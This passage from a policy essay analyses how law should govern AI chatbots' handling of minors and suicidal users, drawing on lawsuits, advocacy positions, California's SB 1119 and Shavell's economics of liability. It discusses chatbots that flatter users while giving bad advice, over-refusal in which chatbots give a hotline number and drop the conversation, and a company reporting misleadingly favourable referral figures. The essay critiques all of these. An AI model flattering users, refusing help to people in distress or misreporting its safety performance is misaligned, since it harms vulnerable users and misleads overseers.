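Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose what they knew. The petitioners in the ChatGPT cases expect terabytes of data and testimony from numerous company witnesses. This evidence could show which safeguards OpenAI considered and why it rejected some of them. But judges often let companies keep such documents confidential, and a settlement can end a case before the public sees any. Families who have lost a child may have to turn down a settlement if they want the records published.

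Courts can occasionally act before the most serious harm occurs. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because her former boyfriend had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her, and within about a week a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). She knew about the danger and could identify the account, but the parents of a teenager who confides only in a chatbot usually don't know that he is in danger or what he has been typing.

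## Voluntary or mandatory: where the arguments divide

Lawsuits mostly begin after somebody has been hurt, so the main dispute is about what the law should require beforehand. Few participants want no law at all. ITIF, which argues in detail for self-regulation, supports legal duties on crisis referral. Fraser and colleagues, who want a broad legal duty, think OpenAI's voluntary rules are in some ways more advanced than the statutes. Participants disagree about how much the law should decide and who should bear the consequences of its mistakes.

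### Four positions

ITIF wants industry coalitions to write baseline standards and legislators to limit themselves to narrow measures, such as a "child flag" that parents could set once on a device and that apps with age-restricted content would have to check. Its main argument is that families differ, so parents should choose. ITIF also argues that a general duty to prevent harm is vague and would lead to "expensive, frivolous lawsuits", and that companies would then protect themselves by withholding useful material about suicide, eating disorders and sexuality.

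This position relies heavily on parents, many of whom never use the controls they already have. ITIF also trusts users' preferences too much. It cites a study in which people preferred flattering models even when the advice was bad, and concludes that legislators should not regulate flattery. But the same finding suggests that a company can profit from a chatbot that flatters users while giving them bad advice.

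Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to minors. Companies would have to test for such harm and publish the results. The group argues against relying on promises because companies can "quietly" walk them back. It also argues that required testing would probably have caught the missing crisis referrals in ChatGPT for Teens before launch. That is plausible, since simple prompts were enough to find them. But OpenAI does test its models on conversations with under-18s, and reported better scores for GPT-6 Astra. Requiring tests would do little to protect minors if companies could choose tests that miss the problem.

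The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group, objects to the side effects of such laws. In a letter about four bills before the Senate, EFF (2026) argues that a service cannot treat teenagers differently without asking adults to prove their age, and that hackers have already breached several age-check providers. It adds that when companies face liability for content that someone later blames for harm, "the safest response is to remove lawful speech". One of the bills would make chatbot companies offer parents a full record of a teenager's conversations. EFF would prefer a privacy law that protects people of all ages.

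EFF's privacy objection is a strong argument against age checks, but it barely applies to safeguards for suicidal users, most of which don't require knowing the user's age. Privacy and protection conflict most over sexual content, parental alerts and special modes for teenagers.

Fraser and colleagues argue that companies that sell friendship "should be obliged to show real care for their customers". They base this on the relationship between the company and the user. A companion app earns money from the user's attachment, and the company controls how affectionate the chatbot is, what it remembers and when it changes. The duty they propose would require more than completing a checklist. Companies would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests.

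That would cover a harm that content rules miss, in which a user slowly becomes isolated without ever seeing a forbidden reply. But it would leave companies unsure what they are required to do, as Fraser and colleagues admit. Britain began with a similarly broad idea for online platforms, and pressure for certainty turned it into fairly specific rules. An American version might also fail in court. EFF reports that federal judges have largely blocked state laws on "age appropriate" design as likely violations of the First Amendment.

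### Why OpenAI backed California's law

OpenAI has been on both sides of this dispute. Its lobbyists opposed an earlier California bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The two then promoted rival ballot measures and merged them in January 2026 into one that Common Sense Media (2026) had written. By August, OpenAI was urging Governor Newsom to sign SB 1119.

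OpenAI's stated reason for supporting the California law is that it combines protection with access. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) praises the law's independent audits, risk assessments and crisis support, and presents it as a state standard "in the absence of federal action". OpenAI (2026) adds in a letter to the governor that "AI is not social media" and that legislators had tried to preserve responsible uses of memory, which ChatGPT uses to recognise worrying patterns.

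OpenAI also has commercial reasons to support SB 1119, though it doesn't give them. The earlier bill could have shut teenagers out of ChatGPT altogether, whereas SB 1119 lets them stay. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens 13 days before the legislature passed the bill, so it had already built much of what the law requires. Common rules also mean that a careful company loses fewer users to rivals with weaker safeguards. The audit rules exempt small companies until 2032, which makes it less likely that OpenAI wanted to burden small competitors.

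The final text also suited companies better than earlier drafts. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*, citing Politico, reports that Altman tried to reach Newsom in the week before the vote, and that a late amendment narrowed the situations in which families could sue. It is unclear whether he influenced the amendment, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly that week. OpenAI's support shows that a large company can accept the law, but it is weak evidence about whether the law is strict enough.

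### Shavell's four questions

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability, which makes a company pay after harm, with regulation, which sets requirements in advance. Shavell, the economist who also analysed the judgment-proof problem, argues that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

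**Knowledge.** Companies know far more than legislators about how their chatbots work, which is a reason to let them choose their methods. But harm from a chatbot can go unnoticed. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that liability works well when victims naturally observe how they came to be hurt, as a pedestrian hit by a car does. The parents of a teenager who confided only in a chatbot may not know what happened, and the company may not know either if it never reads the conversations its classifier missed. This is a good reason to require by law that someone check for harm.

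OpenAI could pay damages for many deaths, but Character.AI could not, and many companion apps are presumably run by even smaller companies. Liability alone will do little to make those apps safer, because a company has less reason to prevent harm if it couldn't pay the full damages.

If a company pays for only one harm in four because the other families never sue or cannot prove their case, a court could in principle restore the company's incentive to prevent harm by multiplying damages by four. In general, damages should be h/q, where h is the harm and q is the chance of being held liable. Higher damages do not deter a company that cannot pay them. They also cannot help where q is close to zero because the transcripts are hidden and causation is hard to prove.

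**Cost.** Liability has an advantage because nobody spends anything on it until harm occurs. Shavell argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) that courts can afford to examine a company's behaviour in more detail than a regulator can, because they examine fewer cases. But lawsuits are expensive. He cites estimates that legal and other costs use up a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Automatic tests such as Spring Health's, which costs about $220 per company, have also made one part of regulation very cheap.

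The case for regulating small companion apps is therefore strong. It is less clear-cut for OpenAI, because lawsuits against a rich company have some effect and can bring out internal records that no inspector would think to request. But even a rich company may underinvest in research. Shavell notes that courts find it hard to treat research as part of reasonable care, so a company is unlikely to lose a case for failing to invent a better way of detecting hints.

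The law can combine liability with regulation. Shavell (1984) found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both is generally better than using either alone, because the regulator lacks knowledge and lawsuits sometimes fail. The earlier model of spending on care can illustrate this. Suppose a small app causes 100/(1 + x) in harm at x units of care and would pay for 1% of it, while a large company causes 2,500/(1 + x) and would pay for 64%. Each unit of care again costs 1, and the regulator sets a minimum of nine units for both.

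| Rule | Small app's care | Large company's care | Total harm plus cost of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | 0 | 39 | 201.5 |
| Minimum standard only | 9 | 9 | 278 |
| Both | 9 | 39 | 120.5 |

The minimum standard makes the small app take care, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the large company well beyond the minimum. A regulator who relied on one standard for both companies could do no better than about 142, by requiring 35 units from each. The numbers are invented, but they show why complying with a regulation should not automatically protect a company from being sued, since with that protection the large company would stop at nine units.

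### Would rules reach the worst products?

A rule that only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic obey would miss the companion apps that did worst in tests. Fines will not solve this, because a company with no assets can ignore a fine as easily as an award of damages. Shavell's remedies include requiring anyone who carries on a risky activity to hold minimum assets, and holding a richer party liable when it has some control over the poor one. For chatbots, the first could mean compulsory insurance, and the second could apply to an app store or the company that supplies the underlying model.

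Australia's code already places duties on distribution platforms, and Fraser and colleagues recommend that other countries do the same. An app that no store will carry loses most of its casual users. These duties don't affect someone who runs a freely available model on a home computer, but that takes some skill, which few 13-year-olds probably have.

Large penalties may also lead small developers to stop serving young users. The revised GUARD Act, the federal bill to keep minors off AI companions, raises the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. Techdirt's *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* (2026), a reposted EFF article, warns that small developers may block minors or abandon some tools. That would be a good result for an app that hardly ever refers suicidal users to help, but a bad one for a careful start-up's app that teaches shy teenagers to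 hold a conversation.

EFF prefers "targeted enforcement against bad actors". A commenter on the article asked what that could mean in practice. A prosecutor can target a bad actor only for breaking a rule, and EFF does not specify which rule.

### Would users move to less guarded apps?

Americans for Responsible Innovation treats the risk that people will switch to less strict chatbots as a reason for binding rules, because one company's voluntary limits don't apply to the others. ITIF makes a similar argument against bans, because children often get around them. Nobody has measured how many people switch, but the share that would have to switch for it to matter depends heavily on which product becomes stricter.

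Suppose a general-purpose chatbot handles 20% of crisis conversations badly, and a new rule cuts this to 10% but annoys some users, who leave for a companion app that handles 85% badly. If d is the share who leave, the rule does as much harm as good when

(1 − d) × 10% + d × 85% = 20%,

so d is about 13%. A rule that drives away more than 13% of these users would make matters worse. Now suppose the rule applies to the companion app instead. A user who leaves it for another companion that is just as bad faces no greater risk, and anyone who goes to a general-purpose chatbot or a friend is better off. This leaves out the distress of losing a familiar character, which a notice period could soften. But it suggests that displacement is a serious objection to tightening the better products alone, and a poor excuse for leaving the worst ones as they are.

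### Would companies refuse too much?

The incentive to do so is real. New York's 2026 law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. If a company thinks that one in 100,000 answers to teenagers about self-harm might bring the maximum penalty, each answer has an expected cost of

$25,000 ÷ 100,000 = 25 cents.

Character.AI earned about 27 cents per user in its best month. An attorney general would rarely seek the maximum penalty for a single reply, but a company that earns so little per user gains almost nothing by answering and can refuse at no cost.

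Uncertainty makes the problem worse because companies may take excessive care when courts can mistake careful behaviour for carelessness, as Shavell's 2008 survey describes. For a chatbot, excessive care would often mean giving a hotline number and changing the subject, which serves the user poorly. EFF is therefore right about the danger, though its letter offers predictions, not measurements, of how chatbots behave under the new laws.

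Legislators could reduce the danger by counting withdrawal as a failure too. A regulator could test whether a chatbot stays in the conversation, answers questions about recovery and lets a child report abuse. It could also base penalties on a pattern of bad replies, so that a single one doesn't ruin a company that tried to help. Neither change would satisfy those who object to the government judging what a chatbot may say at all. R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* argues that the bill is unconstitutional even if its supporters mean well.

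### Can a rule keep pace?

California and New York both rewrote their rules for minors within about a year of their first chatbot laws, which is faster than legislators' reputation suggests. But companies can change a model overnight, and a law that names a specific feature may lock in a mistaken judgment about it. The clearest example is memory, which New York restricted. Memory can deepen a child's attachment to a chatbot, but it can also preserve warning signs.

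Fraser and colleagues find that OpenAI's own rules cover emotional reliance and indirect signs of suicide risk, which the first New York and California laws barely address. This is a real advantage of self-regulation, but OpenAI can weaken those rules as quickly as it improved them. A sensible law would therefore specify the result and let companies choose the method. For example, it could require a chatbot to ask about suicide when a user hints at it, which will still make sense when today's classifiers are obsolete.

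### Do differing state laws cost more than they protect?

Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports that an OpenAI representative, testifying for the bill, warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a single federal framework. Such complaints rarely include an estimate of the cost. A company with OpenAI's revenue can easily afford to write a different notice for each state, but a start-up with four employees may find that the legal advice alone costs more than the safeguards.

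Companies can often avoid the nuisance of differing state laws by following the strictest one everywhere. This extends protection to states that have passed nothing, but also extends the law's mistakes. If OpenAI applied New York's limit on remembering health information across the country, teenagers in Ohio would lose a safeguard because of how New York drafted its law.

A federal minimum that let states go further would protect children in every state but leave many of the differences between state laws. Replacing state rules with a single federal law would remove those differences, but California and New York would lose their current protections if Congress chose weaker ones. For now, the differences are also somewhat useful, because researchers can compare products before and after each law takes effect. So little is known about what works that a few years of variation seem worth the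 legal fees, provided that small companies get clear guidance.

### How a company can comply and still fail

Suppose a companion app for adults adopts a crisis protocol. Its classifier looks for open statements about suicide, shows a hotline number and records the referral. The company publishes the protocol on its website. In one month, 1,000 of its users are at risk. Of these, 300 say so openly and 700 only hint, like the man who broke off from his job application. The classifier catches 98% of the first group and 5% of the second:

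- Referred after an open statement: 300 × 0.98 = 294
- Referred after a hint: 700 × 0.05 = 35
- Not referred: 1,000 − 329 = 671

The company can truthfully report 329 referrals and a 98% success rate with open statements, even though it missed two-thirds of the people at risk. A prosecutor could argue that reasonable efforts must include looking for hints, but would first have to find out about the 665 people who hinted and got no referral. The table shows how six kinds of rule would apply to this app.

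| Rule | Effect on this app | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish test results | Exposes the gap if the test includes hints | The company may choose an easy test |
| Outside audit | Finds the gap if auditors read unflagged conversations | Auditors may depend on the company's fees |
| Performance threshold | Forces the company to close the gap or withdraw the app | Experts must agree on a good reply |
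| Prescribed features | None, since the app has the required protocol | The list of features goes out of date |
| Co-regulation | Depends on what the industry code covers | Industry may capture the regulator |
| Ban for minors | None, since the users are adults | Requires age checks for everyone |

Publishing results is the least intrusive of these and could help even if no regulator acted, because schools, journalists, app stores and families' lawyers would read them. But the results must come from a common test that the company did not choose, with separate scores for open statements and hints.

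Audits can reveal more, because an auditor can read real conversations with identifying details removed. The failures of children's privacy certification suggest that a regulator should assign the auditor and collect the fee. EFF's concern about stores of intimate data also applies to audits, so auditors should work on small samples inside the company's systems and take no copies.

A threshold is the only rule in the table that directly requires good replies. It is also practical to enforce. Suppose a regulator runs 300 hidden test conversations and requires good replies in at least 278. A chatbot that handles 95% of such conversations well would pass about 97% of the time, while one that handles 90% well would pass only about 7% of the time. Choosing the threshold is harder. In the Oxford test with scattered signs of distress, the best model met the standard 87% of the time and most met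 it less than 10% of the time, so a 95% requirement would have removed every product. A regulator could start a little below the best proven result and raise the threshold as models improve. Utah uses a different standard for mental health chatbots, which must pose "no greater risk" than a human therapist does. Applying it would require measuring how often therapists miss the same signs.

Prescribing specific features works for cheap measures that nobody seriously disputes, such as a working helpline number, but it is a poor way to regulate the rest of a conversation. Co-regulation can adapt more easily, and Fraser and colleagues consider Australia's version the most balanced of those they compared. They disclose that one of them, Raffaele Ciriello, has an honorary advisory role with the regulator that runs it. The Australian code also requires complaint procedures, annual reports and dedicated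 safety staff, though Fraser and colleagues warn that companies may treat these requirements as a formality.

People disagree most about banning minors from AI companions. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, argues that companions can serve minors as tutors, coaches or therapists and that a ban cuts parents out. EFF imagines an isolated teenager practising conversation, or a soldier abroad who sets up a storyteller for a young child. Such uses exist or soon will, but they do not require an app that encourages suicidal users. A ban could apply to each companion product only until it passes a hidden test with simulated teenagers. Companies would then have a reason to make their chatbots safe for minors instead of just turning minors away. Age checks would remain, so adults who value their anonymity would still lose some privacy.
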